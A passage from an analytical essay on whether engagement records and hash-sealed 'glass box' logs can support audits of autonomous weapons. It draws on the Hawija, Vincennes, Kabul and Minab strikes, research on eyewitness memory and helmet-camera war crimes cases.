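The Dutch government later set up a commission of inquiry, led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager, which asked for this footage repeatedly over a year and a half. In November 2022 the defence ministry replied that the footage did not exist. The ministry said that staff had judged it irrelevant and that the recording had been overwritten the next day. Several soldiers told the commission that they had seen the footage.

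The commission published its findings in January 2025 without the footage. The ministry found it two months later, after questions from the newspaper *de Volkskrant*. The minister told parliament in a letter, *F-16 videobeelden Hawija en missie-archivering* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2025), that staff had come across it during a wider search for a court case. It was in a mission archive that had been at Leeuwarden air base since 2017.

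The footage changed some of the inquiry's conclusions. In a letter to the minister, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025) wrote that the bombing had destroyed the whole industrial zone and part of the nearest residential area. The commission kept its main finding, that the Dutch had lacked intelligence and knowingly taken risks, but now concluded that the commander of the Dutch detachment should have included his suspicion of civilian casualties in his report. If he had done so and described the damage to homes, prosecutors would have opened an investigation immediately.

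Another commission, under Harm Brouwer, investigated how the ministry had missed the footage. It found that the originals had been in archives at two air bases, Leeuwarden and Volkel, throughout the inquiry. According to the minister's summary in Ministerie van Defensie's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), the commission found no sign that anyone had deliberately withheld the footage. It blamed misunderstandings, changes of staff, confusion over terms and poor organisation. The ministry had even given Sorgdrager's commission a compilation containing parts of the footage, but nobody had recognised them. Brouwer's commission also thought the footage had been of limited military use in 2015, because an American drone had taken sharper pictures. That may help explain why so few people remembered it.

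The ministry's archiving rules were still inadequate in 2026. According to a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Defensie (2026), government inspectors found that the ministry had no single definition of a mission archive and had not clearly assigned responsibility for the files. An army with thousands of autonomous weapons would produce far more files than a few F-16s do.

In a British case, staff are suspected of deliberately destroying records. An inquiry is examining allegations that UK special forces unlawfully killed people in Afghanistan. A server at their headquarters, ITS1, held data relevant to an earlier military police investigation. Arab News' *SAS commanders ordered to preserve information for Royal Military Police* quotes a legal submission by one family's lawyers, which alleges that staff permanently deleted an "unknown quantity of data" shortly before investigators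 arrived. Forces News' *Royal Military Police told to 'take no action'* reports that the inquiry heard the military police regarded the deletion as irreversible and as direct disobedience of their demand to preserve everything. The inquiry also heard that the military police had been told to take no action about it.

Some of the data survived on back-up drives. The Independent reported that the inquiry learned in December 2023 where the drives were, and seized data from them with the help of a military crime unit. According to the BBC, special forces had blocked earlier attempts by the military police to copy the server. An engagement record on a server would be just as easy to delete as these files, which were not weapon recordings. Without the back-ups, investigators could not have recovered the data or known how much was missing.

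Routine overwriting can remove evidence without anyone wanting to hide it. Commissie Brouwer's *Onderzoeksrapport naar de teruggevonden F-16 videobeelden Hawija (Irak)* (2026) explains that an F-16 pilot has to switch the recorder on, and that on flights too long for its storage, pilots switched it off during the less important stretches. In written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme*, 2025), the minister said that staff normally downloaded the footage of an attack from one or two minutes before the weapon's use until two minutes after, then put the memory cartridge back in the aircraft for reuse.

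Four minutes of video may be enough to check which building a bomb hit, but it would often be too little to judge the attacker's precautions, since a family might have entered ten minutes earlier. An autonomous weapon that searches for an hour before it attacks would need a longer recording, because footage of the search could show whether it passed over civilians or rejected similar targets. The army would also have to keep the files for many years. Parliament asked for the Hawija inquiry almost five years after the bombing.

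### Sealing a record with a hash

Back-ups protect a record against loss, but a state that holds every copy could still edit them all. Mark Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, propose a way for outsiders to detect such edits without holding the record. It uses hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from files. Changing any part of a file changes its code, and nobody can work back from the code to the file. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the word "hello" produces a code beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" produces one beginning 185f8db3. The full code is 32 bytes long, whether the file is one word or an hour of video.

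The scheme works as follows for an invented attack by a remotely controlled drone on 3 May:

1. **The console saves the record.** The operator selects a truck at 14:30:52 and gives the order to fire at 14:31:07.0. The record covers the period from just before the selection until just after the order. It contains the video and data that the operator saw, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and commander.
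2. **A "glass box" seals it.** This device, attached to the console, stores the record's hash and the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call it a glass box because its hardware and software would be open to inspection, unlike those of a black box.
3. **The drone stores matching evidence.** A glass box on the drone detects the missile launch at 14:31:07.8. It stores that time and a hash of the drone's own data. The console then sends its hash and time over the radio link, and the drone's box stores those too.
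4. **Inspectors collect the hashes.** In June, officials from an international treaty organisation visit the base, check that the boxes work and copy their contents. The army keeps the recordings.
5. **Inspectors check the original.** The following February they ask for the record of the attack, perhaps because witnesses said that the drones reacted too fast for a human. They calculate its hash and compare it with the one they collected in June.

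If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the file since the box sealed it. If an officer had cut out three seconds of video in July, the hashes would differ. Once the hashes are shown to match, the inspectors can watch the operator's hands in the video and confirm that the order came 0.8 seconds before the launch. The console's hash in the drone's box shows that the console and the drone were in contact. Altmann expects inspectors to wait some months, though probably not much more than a year, before they see the original, so that the information no longer helps the enemy.

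Most of the technology already exists. Altmann points out that armed forces routinely record remotely controlled attacks and that hashing software is widely used, so he expects the extra cost to be negligible. He also thinks states could start without a treaty by giving the hashes to a trusted intermediary that could confirm whether a recording was authentic.

Gubrud and Altmann's design stores a time with every hash. An enemy who stole the hash database would therefore learn how often an army attacked and when, although Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief would get only "strings of gibberish". The treaty organisation could protect the times by accepting them in encrypted form and asking for the key later.

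They also want states to be able to reveal selected parts of a record. If the whole file has a single hash, inspectors can't check one part without seeing everything. The box could instead hash each second of each layer separately, then calculate one hash from all those hashes. The army could hand over ten seconds of video with the hashes for the rest, and inspectors could confirm that those ten seconds belonged to the sealed record.

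Archivists would have to preserve the exact original file, because converting a video to a new format changes its hash even if the picture looks the same. The compilation that contained parts of the Hawija footage would have failed a hash check even though its pictures were real.

### Without an operator or a link

Gubrud and Altmann designed the scheme to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. A drone that needs a human order to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could convert one into the other by installing different software after an inspection. They concluded that inspectors could only verify human control of each attack after it had happened.

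Using their scheme to audit autonomous weapons, which they did not intend, therefore removes much of its evidence. Nobody's hands are on the controls when the weapon attacks. Inspectors have no order to fire whose time they can compare with the launch, and a jammed drone can't receive a hash from the console. Faking an attack record in the original scheme would require making two devices agree, but with an autonomous weapon, most of the evidence comes from the weapon alone.

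The console could still seal a record of what people did before the flight. While the drone is on the ground, a glass box could store hashes of its targeting model, its release rule and its mission limits, along with the identity of the person who activated the drone. This part of the record would survive even if the drone were destroyed. If an army later claimed that the drone had looked only for military trucks, inspectors could check the claim against the sealed settings.

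During the flight, the drone could calculate a new hash every second from the latest data and the previous hash, so each hash would depend on everything recorded before it. If the drone regained contact for a moment, it would only have to send the latest 32-byte hash to make any later change to the record up to that point detectable. If it flew home, inspectors would notice any edits made to the video between the landing and the inspection.

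A hash can't replace a lost file, though. If the drone sends its 32-byte hash and then explodes, inspectors will know that a record existed but not what it contained. The modified scheme therefore suits armed drones that return to base much better than those that destroy themselves.

### How a state could still cheat

Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically. A matching hash only proves that the data haven't changed since the box sealed them, and they may already have been false by then. In the original scheme, an operator could press the button whenever the computer recommended it, and the video of his hands would look normal. With an autonomous weapon, an army could feed the recorder old video of an empty road, or program the software to log a different score from the one it used.

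Inspectors who had the sealed video and the sealed model could detect a false score by running the model on the video again. False video is harder to detect. Manufacturers could build cameras that digitally sign each frame, so that inspectors could tell if anyone swapped frames later, but an army could still point such a camera at a screen showing false video. Inspectors would also want evidence that the army didn't control, such as witnesses' phone videos, missile fragments and satellite images.

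A record that matches its hash can still contain accidental errors, such as a mismatch between the clocks on the console and the drone. The Patriot's crews did not know that their clock was drifting, so inspectors would have to test the clocks as well as the hashes.

An army could also leave an engagement out of the records by using a weapon without a glass box. Random checks would not find it, because inspectors can only pick from the attacks the army has registered. For registered attacks, random checks work well. If the army registered 1,000 attacks and later altered the records of 20, inspectors who requested 100 at random would have about an 88% chance of picking at least one of the altered records.

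Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon and submit its glass box for inspection. Each box could also number its entries, so that a missing entry would leave a gap in the sequence. Inspectors could count missiles too. If a base received 200 and has 150 left, the records should show 50 launches. This would be harder with cheap drones that soldiers assemble near the front, because people outside the unit may not know how many there were. Inspectors would then depend on witnesses to report attacks, and could check whether any recorded attack took place at the reported time.

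Finally, the state can refuse to hand over the file or claim to have lost it. The stored hash would at least stop the state from denying that the file had ever existed. In the Hawija case, an entry from June 2015 would have given Sorgdrager's commission proof of a specific recording to ask for. It would not have shown where the recording was, or whether the ministry was hiding it or couldn't find it.

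A treaty could deal with this by requiring the army to deposit an encrypted copy with an outside body within days of each attack. Several parties could each hold part of the key, so nobody could open the file alone. Whether states would agree to that, or to releasing any originals, is a political matter. The treaty could also let inspectors presume the worst when a state fails to produce a record. That would be reasonable if the drone returned and its data reached a server. But if the drone exploded while jammed, honest and dishonest armies would give the same explanation for the missing record, and the hash would not help inspectors tell them apart.

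## Whether the record shows that the attack was right

Suppose the drone that fired at the truck flies home, and its record matches the hash that inspectors collected. The inspectors then know what the drone recorded, but they may not know whether it hit an army truck or a farmer's, or whether the attack was lawful.

Asking whether an attack was right means asking four things at once. For one invented attack, the answers might look like this:

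| Question | Answer | Where an auditor finds it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the sensors register? | A warm, box-shaped vehicle with a canvas cover | Sensor data |
| What did the system conclude? | Military truck, score 0.91 | Detections, tracks and scores |
| What was the target in fact? | An old army truck that a farmer had bought at auction | Wreckage, the body, sale papers, neighbours |
| Was the attack lawful? | Perhaps, if nobody could reasonably have known about the sale | What the people behind the attack knew and could have found out |

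A complete, authentic record establishes what the sensors registered and what the system concluded. It is also evidence, sometimes strong, of what the target was, but it isn't conclusive, because an auditor who watches the same video may make the same error as the software. Whether the attack was lawful depends largely on what people knew, and the weapon records little of that.

Whether an attack hit a military target is a separate question from whether it was lawful. An attack that kills a farmer by mistake can be lawful if the mistake was reasonable, and one that destroys an army truck can be unlawful if the commander expected it to kill the passengers of a bus alongside.

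### The tapes from the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way to Dubai, killing about 290 people. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards it. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles.

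Rogers made the decision himself, so this was not an autonomous attack, but it is close to the best case for engagement records. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar with computers that track targets, had recorded everything it processed. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), couriers took the tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia under a documented chain of custody. Engineers there extracted the aircraft's position and movement second by second. They could also reconstruct every button the operators had pressed and the information available on their displays.

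The tapes contradicted the crew on several points:

| | What the crew reported | What the tapes showed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Falling rapidly as the aircraft approached | Rising from take-off until the missiles hit at 13,500 feet |
| Transponder signal | Mode II, code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s | Mode III, code 6760, which the control tower had assigned to the airliner |
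| Course | Away from the airliner's route, into an attack position | Inside the 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 or 4 miles from its centre |

Investigators relying on witnesses alone would probably have gotten the altitude wrong, because the sailor who reported the descent was certain of it and three others on watch supported him.

The transponder error is a bigger problem for defenders of records because the signal was real. A transponder is a radio that answers a ship's query with a code, and a receiver on the Vincennes picked up a Mode II reply. The operator had aimed the query at the area around Bandar Abbas airfield, and the range setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day also carried signals unusually far. The reply may therefore have come from a military aircraft on the ground, although investigators could not verify this. An autonomous weapon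 could also attribute a real signal to the wrong object, and its log would then accurately record that it had received an F-14's code.

Investigators also struggled to explain why the crew reported a descent when the sailor's display would have shown the altitude rising. The navy brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is convinced of a story rejects data that do not fit it.

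The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a different explanation. The Vincennes had been tracking the airliner as number 4474, but the computer switched it to 4131, the number that another American ship, the Sides, was using, and reassigned 4474 to an American navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. A navy would respond to this explanation by changing how the software reuses numbers, and to the psychiatrist's by changing its training. Both explanations may be partly right, because the mix-up doesn't obviously explain why the sailor kept volunteering reports of a descent.

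Even if the crew had used the tapes perfectly, they could not have known what kind of aircraft was approaching. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Either an airliner or an attacker could have been flying at that altitude. A fighter could send a Mode III code to disguise itself, and Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships that April had sent no code. Investigators later identified the aircraft with the help of its flight plan, information from the Sides, intelligence and the bodies in the water. They did not have its flight recorder, wreckage or passenger list, which they had asked Iran for.

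Still, David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, had similar data and correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, because he saw a steady climb and no fighter radar. He didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed its radar gave a better picture than his. Five days earlier, the navy had also sent its ships a schedule that listed Flight 655 as leaving at 06:20 GMT on Sundays. That Sunday, the flight left 27 minutes late.

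Crowe and General George Crist, who led US Central Command, studied the same tapes and disagreed about the effect of the false altitude report. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal" and censured the officer who had passed it to Rogers without looking at his own display. Crowe doubted that one piece of information would have decided the matter, and the defence secretary followed his advice to withdraw the censure. Both men supported Rogers's decision to fire. No recording could settle their disagreement, because it was about how much weight Rogers had given to something he was told.

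An autonomous weapon would have an advantage here, because engineers could rerun its software with the altitude report corrected and see whether it still fired. They would learn what caused the attack, but not whether it was lawful. No court decided whether the attack on Flight 655 was lawful, because the United States and Iran settled their case at the International Court of Justice in 1996.

### Misreading the video in Kabul

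On 29 August 2021 an American drone destroyed a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. The military believed that the driver was about to bomb the airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans three days earlier. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children.

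The military's drones followed the Corolla around the city for about eight hours and filmed men loading it with containers, which analysts took for explosives. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack a "righteous strike".

Footage from a security camera that the military did not control helped to correct the mistake. Reporters from The New York Times obtained it from Ahmadi's office, and it showed him and his colleagues filling containers with water. They also interviewed his relatives and examined the courtyard for signs of a larger explosion. A week after they published their findings, the military admitted that it had killed only civilians.

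Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the attack. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The drone video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, but the people watching had concluded that no child was there. Said thought the child would have been easy to miss at the time, and he found no violation of the law of war.

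The public saw the footage only after The New York Times sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. Central Command handed over about 25 minutes of silent video from two drones, which the newspaper published in January 2022. A year later the newspaper obtained part of the military's initial investigation. Analysts had suspected civilian deaths from the video within minutes and had concluded within three hours that at least three children had died. The military still defended the attack for more than two weeks, and outsiders had to investigate it without the video.

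An outside reviewer can misread footage too, partly because of where the camera was. Broderick Turner, Eugene Caruso and colleagues tested this with police videos in *Body Camera Footage Leads to Lower Judgments of Intent than Dash Camera Footage* (2019). In eight experiments with 2,119 participants, people who watched an incident on body camera video judged the officer's actions to be less intentional than people who watched the same incident on dashboard camera video. The effect appeared with both staged and real incidents. One reason was that the officer wearing the camera is barely visible in body camera footage.

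A drone's footage also doesn't show the drone or the officers who activated it. Reviewers see the truck and the man beside it, so they may judge the attack to be less deliberate than if they had watched it from the street. This is an analogy, because Turner and colleagues did not test drone footage or military reviewers, and a machine has no intention to judge. But reviewers will judge the people who launched the drone, so they have a reason to look for video from the ground as well.

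Playback speed can shift judgments the other way. In *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (2016), Caruso, Burns and Converse ran four experiments with 1,610 people, using footage of a real murder and of violent tackles in American football. People who watched in slow motion judged the acts more intentional, partly because they felt that the person had more time to act. In further experiments, watching at both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it. An auditor who spends a week on ten seconds of video could likewise expect too much of a crew that saw it once. On the Vincennes, Rogers had less than a minute to decide after the airliner came within about ten miles.

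### Outdated target data in Minab

The drone in Kabul filmed evidence of the mistake, but a weapon's record may contain no sign of an error that was already in the target list. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian harm in war, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children.

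The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guards base that American forces were attacking. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two people briefed on the findings told CNN the same, and two sources confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the inquiry pointed to an American strike. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, satellite images confirm that the school had become separate from the base between 2013 and 2016. It had its own fence, bright paint and playgrounds.

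The missile was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to coordinates that people choose. A perfect record of its flight would presumably show that it reached those coordinates and hit the building its planners had chosen. An auditor with only this record would conclude that everything had worked.

The evidence of the mistake was in intelligence files. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, which found that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. In a letter, Senator Kaine's office complains that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

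Later reporting put more of the blame on commanders. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that three sources told CNN in July that senior officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings had appeared on the platform that staff used to develop targets. Both accounts could be true, because the analyst's note about the school may never have reached the commanders, while a general alert about the age of the intelligence did. But the accounts suggest different failures, one a badly connected database and the other a risk that people knowingly took.

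These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources. CNN reported that an independent team submitted its findings to Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the delay since then on the need to examine failures going back years. Associated Press (2026) found that more than 120 days after the attack, the government had neither released the findings nor directly accepted blame. It also reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school site.

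The reported findings do not identify an algorithm as the cause of the attack on the school, though many people suspected artificial intelligence at first and had some reason to. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence data, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. According to The Decoder, Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former officials and others who blamed the human analysts who compile and check target lists. That article appeared in March, before the reports about ignored warnings, so it does not settle which humans were at fault.

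Public reporting does not establish whether Maven ever ranked or suggested the school. Even if it did, the error came from the database, where the label dated from when the building belonged to the base, and any program relying on that database would have repeated it. Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the attack by comparing satellite images or searching the internet, and notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. That is plausible only if somebody had connected the software to sources other than the faulty database.

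An autonomous weapon could inherit the same error from its mission limits. If an officer marks a school as a barracks and tells a drone to attack vehicles inside the fence, the drone may correctly identify a van, follow all its rules and kill a teacher. If its camera filmed the playground, the recording would help an auditor, but the auditor would still need the intelligence files to find out why anyone thought the site was a barracks.

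### How common targets are

A weapon that picks out its own targets also depends on how common real targets are in the area it searches, and no single log entry contains that information.

Suppose a detector flags 95% of military trucks and wrongly flags 3% of other vehicles. An army uses it on two roads. Near the front, 10% of the vehicles are military trucks. Near a market town, only 1% are. For every 10,000 vehicles that pass, the detector would produce these results:

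| | Near the front | Near the market town |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks | 1,000 | 100 |
| Military trucks flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Other vehicles | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 270 | 297 |
| Share of flags that are right | 78% | 24% |

The detector is equally good on both roads, but there are so many civilian vehicles near the market town that a 3% error rate produces three times as many false flags as true ones. The log entry for a flagged vehicle could be identical in both places, including the score.

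The same problem affects the score itself. Engineers can adjust a detector so that 91% of the vehicles it scores at 0.91 in tests really are military trucks, but that figure only holds for the mix of vehicles in the tests. If half of those were military trucks, a score of 0.91 means odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of a military truck. Near the market town, civilian vehicles outnumber military trucks by 99 to 1, so the odds become about 10 to 99. The vehicle then has roughly a 9% chance of being a military truck. (This assumes that both kinds of vehicle look the same on the road as in the tests, which is generous.)

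An auditor can recover some of the missing information if the drone logged every vehicle it saw, including those it ignored. If *p* is the share of vehicles on the road that are military trucks, the detector flags a share of 0.95*p* + 0.03(1 − *p*) of all vehicles. If it flagged 3.92% of the vehicles in the log, then *p* is 1%. This is another reason to store the logs of whole flights and not just the moments around each attack.

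However, this estimate is sensitive to the detector's error rate. If the detector wrongly flags 3.5% of civilian vehicles on this road instead of 3%, perhaps because many local farmers drive old army trucks, the same log implies that fewer than 0.5% of the vehicles are military and only 11% of the flags are right. To find out which error rate applies, someone has to check what a sample of the flagged vehicles really were.

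Independent corroboration can make an identification much more reliable. A vehicle near the market town that one detector flags has a 24% chance of being a military truck. If a second detector that is equally accurate but makes unrelated errors also flags it, the chance rises to 91%. Twenty frames from the same camera raise that chance far less, because a farm truck that looks military in one frame will probably look military in the next. A release rule that requires 20 high scores in a row may therefore look much more cautious in the log than it is.

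Agreement among several people is weak evidence if they all relied on the same information. Crowe noted that the three sailors on the Vincennes who supported the report that the aircraft was descending might not have reached that conclusion independently. In Minab, each new review of the school added little if the reviewer started from the same outdated data. An auditor who finds five approvals in a file therefore needs to know how many of the five people checked new information.

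### What a reasonable commander would have known

The reasonable-commander test depends on the information reasonably available at the time of the attack, not on what the target turned out to be. Lawyers often trace it to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops destroyed much of northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him, which they did not do. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the danger, as it appeared to him, was enough for him to honestly believe that the destruction was necessary.

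The modern test requires a commander to be reasonable as well as honest. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied the standard of a reasonably well-informed person "making reasonable use of the information available". Under that standard, a commander can't defend an attack by claiming ignorance of information that he had but ignored.

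Defenders of engagement records can argue that if the law judges an attack on the information available at the time, a record of the information the weapon had is exactly the evidence a court needs. On this argument, the record can fall short of ground truth because ground truth is not the legal standard. When a soldier makes the attack, the court has to rely on memory, and in the Vincennes case four people badly misremembered the same altitude.

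This reply is strong when a person watches the weapon's display and decides whether to fire. It is weaker for an autonomous weapon, because the commander makes the main decision when switching it on, perhaps an hour before the attack, and may never see the truck. The relevant information is then what the commander knew at activation about the road, the detector's error rates and the weapon's earlier missions.

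If an officer reads a report that 1% of the traffic on the road near the market town is military and then sends the drone there, the officer should expect about three out of four flags to be wrong. International law sets no minimum percentage, but under the First Additional Protocol a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and it is hard to see how a reasonable commander could accept those odds. Yet each attack might look well founded in the drone's record, with a clear image and a high score, and the strongest evidence against the officer would be the traffic report.

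### Checks that nobody made

To judge precautions, an auditor has to establish what the people behind the attack could have checked but didn't. Sometimes the record is enough. The Vincennes tapes showed that the correct altitude was available on a display in front of the officer who passed on the wrong one. In the invented attack on the truck, the drone fired 23 seconds after it lost track of a man nearby. If the record also shows that the drone had fuel for another 20 minutes and that the truck was parked, an auditor can infer that the drone could have waited for him to reappear.

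The omissions in Minab were of a different kind. According to a description quoted in The Intercept (2026), staff are supposed to corroborate the target with other intelligence before such a strike, then assess it and the risk to civilians in as near to real time as possible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded from the use of outdated intelligence that the US had failed to take all feasible precautions. The evidence for that conclusion is what the attackers apparently did not use, such as recent satellite images and public listings. A log of what a weapon or its operators did will not list every source they neglected, so the auditor has to look for those sources.

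Armies could make some omissions visible by having target-development software log every warning it displays, who dismissed it and what reason they gave. If CNN's sources are right, such a log for Minab would be far more useful to a prosecutor than anything stored in the missile. Software could also record whether staff carried out optional checks. A dated entry would show whether Central Command used an optional procedure for testing the accuracy of the intelligence behind the target, which remains unclear, according to The Decoder.

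What is feasible also depends on the time available. Rogers had under a minute, whereas the American military had about ten years to notice that the building in Minab had become a school. An auditor of an autonomous weapon should look at both the seconds before launch and the days before activation. A drone attacking an incoming missile may have no time to check its target again, but its commander usually had time before activating it to find out whether airliners crossed the area.

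### Weighing harm against advantage

On proportionality, the weapon's record can help an auditor judge how much civilian harm the attacker expected. It may show people near the target, but it won't show how many were inside a house unless a sensor could detect them or someone had entered an estimate.

The record contains much less information about military advantage. Suppose the truck was carrying rockets that the enemy planned to fire at a town that evening. A commander might reasonably accept more risk to bystanders than if it had been carrying tents, but the video would look the same. Arkin's design would log the importance someone assigned to the target, such as 2 out of 5, but an auditor would still need the intelligence behind that rating.

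The Kabul strike shows how much can depend on that intelligence. An officer who believed that the Corolla was about to explode among crowds at the airport could have considered several civilian deaths proportionate. To decide whether that belief was reasonable, an auditor would need both the video of the car and the reports that first made analysts suspect a white Corolla.

Auditors with every document might still disagree, because the law provides no scale for comparing civilian lives with military gains. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked military officers and academic experts about the same hypothetical attacks. The respondents differed widely over how much civilian harm a given military gain could justify. They all had the same information, so a better record would not have resolved their disagreement.

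## What soldiers and crewed weapons already record

The argument for the digital trail includes the claim that nobody can audit soldiers in the same way. There is good evidence that soldiers' own accounts are unreliable. But soldiers have worn cameras for years, and armies can record the crews of remotely piloted drones while they work, so an auditor may have much more than those accounts.

### What witnesses forget and what they won't report

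American troops who might be captured train at survival schools, where instructors hold them in a mock prison camp and interrogate them, sometimes slapping them or punching them in the stomach. The schools suit memory research because the stress is severe and the researchers know who interrogated whom. Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered during exposure to highly intense stress*, tested whether 509 navy and marine personnel could recognise their captors about a day later. Death Penalty Information Center's *Study Finds High Risk of Error in Eyewitness Identification* gives the shares who picked the right person:

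| | After high stress | After low stress |
|---|---|---|
| From a line-up | 30% | 62% |
| From photographs shown one at a time | 49% | 76% |

People who were certain of their choice were no more likely to be right than people who had doubts. An investigator with nothing but witnesses therefore can't just believe the most confident one. (The sailor who misreported the altitude of Iran Air Flight 655 was certain too.)

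Other people can also change what a witness remembers. *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events* (Morgan, Southwick and colleagues, 2013) describes a second experiment, with 861 trainees. About an hour after the interrogation, a researcher went into some trainees' cells, handed them a photograph of a man who had not interrogated them, and asked whether their interrogator had given them food or a blanket. The trainees later looked for their interrogator among nine photographs, none of which showed him. In some conditions, more than half of those who had seen the misleading photograph wrongly picked one of the men. An army that wants useful statements should therefore take them before the soldiers compare stories or watch any video.

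Neither experiment involved a firefight, and remembering a face isn't the same as remembering whether a man was holding a rifle. The survival schools may also be an extreme case. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory* combined 27 tests of identification and 36 of recall for details. High stress made both less accurate, but the average effect size was −0.31, which statisticians usually consider between small and medium.

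Soldiers may also choose not to report what they remember. Arkin cites a survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006) that asked troops whether they would report a comrade who injured or killed a noncombatant. Troops were even less willing to report needless damage to private property, with only 43% of the soldiers and 30% of the marines agreeing that they would. About 10% said they had themselves mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging their property.

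The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. Officials quoted in the Sun Journal said they had chosen the units with the most exposure to combat, so the percentages don't describe the whole army, though those are the units an auditor would most want to check. The questions about reporting were also hypothetical, so some people who promised to report a killing would protect a friend instead, and others might report a murder despite not having promised to.

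A camera can correct an honest soldier's memory, but a soldier who wants to hide a crime will try to keep it off camera. The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force's *IGADF Afghanistan Inquiry Public Release Version* (2020) contains allegations of 39 unlawful killings by or involving Australian troops, none of them in the heat of battle. The inquiry interviewed 423 witnesses and reviewed more than 25,000 images. If the allegations are true, stress and bad memory do little to explain why the killings stayed hidden.

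Some soldiers used photographs to hide killings, and a review that relied on those photographs would have cleared them. The Queenslander's *Consequences murky for out-of-control special forces* (2026) describes a later report by the inspector-general on "throwdowns", in which soldiers killed Afghan civilians and photographed the bodies with weapons to make them look like combatants. The practice was "widely known", and officers did nothing about it.

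### Killings filmed on helmet cameras

Footage from helmet cameras has led to prosecutions. In September 2011 a British marine's helmet camera filmed Sergeant Alexander Blackman, whom the courts at first called Marine A, with a badly wounded Taliban fighter in Helmand province, Afghanistan. Blackman had the man moved out of view of a military surveillance camera, shot him in the chest and told the other marines that he had broken the Geneva Convention.

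Civilian police found the video about a year later on a marine's laptop while investigating something else. No military review had uncovered it. A court martial convicted Blackman of murder in 2013. In March 2017 appeal judges reduced the conviction to manslaughter because psychiatrists had found that he had a mental disorder at the time of the killing, and he left prison the following month.

The Australian case has not yet come to trial. In May 2012 a dog handler's helmet camera filmed Oliver Schulz, a soldier in the Special Air Service Regiment (SAS), shooting an Afghan man named Dad Mohammad in a wheat field. *Former SAS trooper to be first Australian soldier to face war crime trial* (Rubinsztein-Dunlop, 2025) describes the footage shown in court. An army dog attacks Mohammad and its handler calls it off. Schulz points his weapon at Mohammad, who is lying on the ground, asks three times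 whether he should "drop" him, and fires three shots.

Villagers complained within months. Military investigators were told that Mohammad had a radio and was "tactically manoeuvring", and they concluded that the killing was lawful because he had posed a direct threat. The criminal investigation began only after Australian television broadcast the footage in 2020. Police charged Schulz with the war crime of murder in 2023, and he has pleaded not guilty. AAP's *War crimes trial could be years away for ex-SAS soldier* reports that the trial will not begin before 2027, partly because officials had not decided which evidence each side's lawyers could see. The case was still before the courts at the end of October 2026.

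These two cases show that investigators can audit a soldier's killing from a recording. But the audits have been haphazard, since one video surfaced through an unrelated police search and the other through journalists. Nobody knows how many similar videos are still on laptops. Heyns proposed that states review all footage after every lethal use of an autonomous weapon. The same rule for helmet cameras would have brought both videos to an investigator within days, if the marines and soldiers had handed them in.

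### The convoy in Uruzgan

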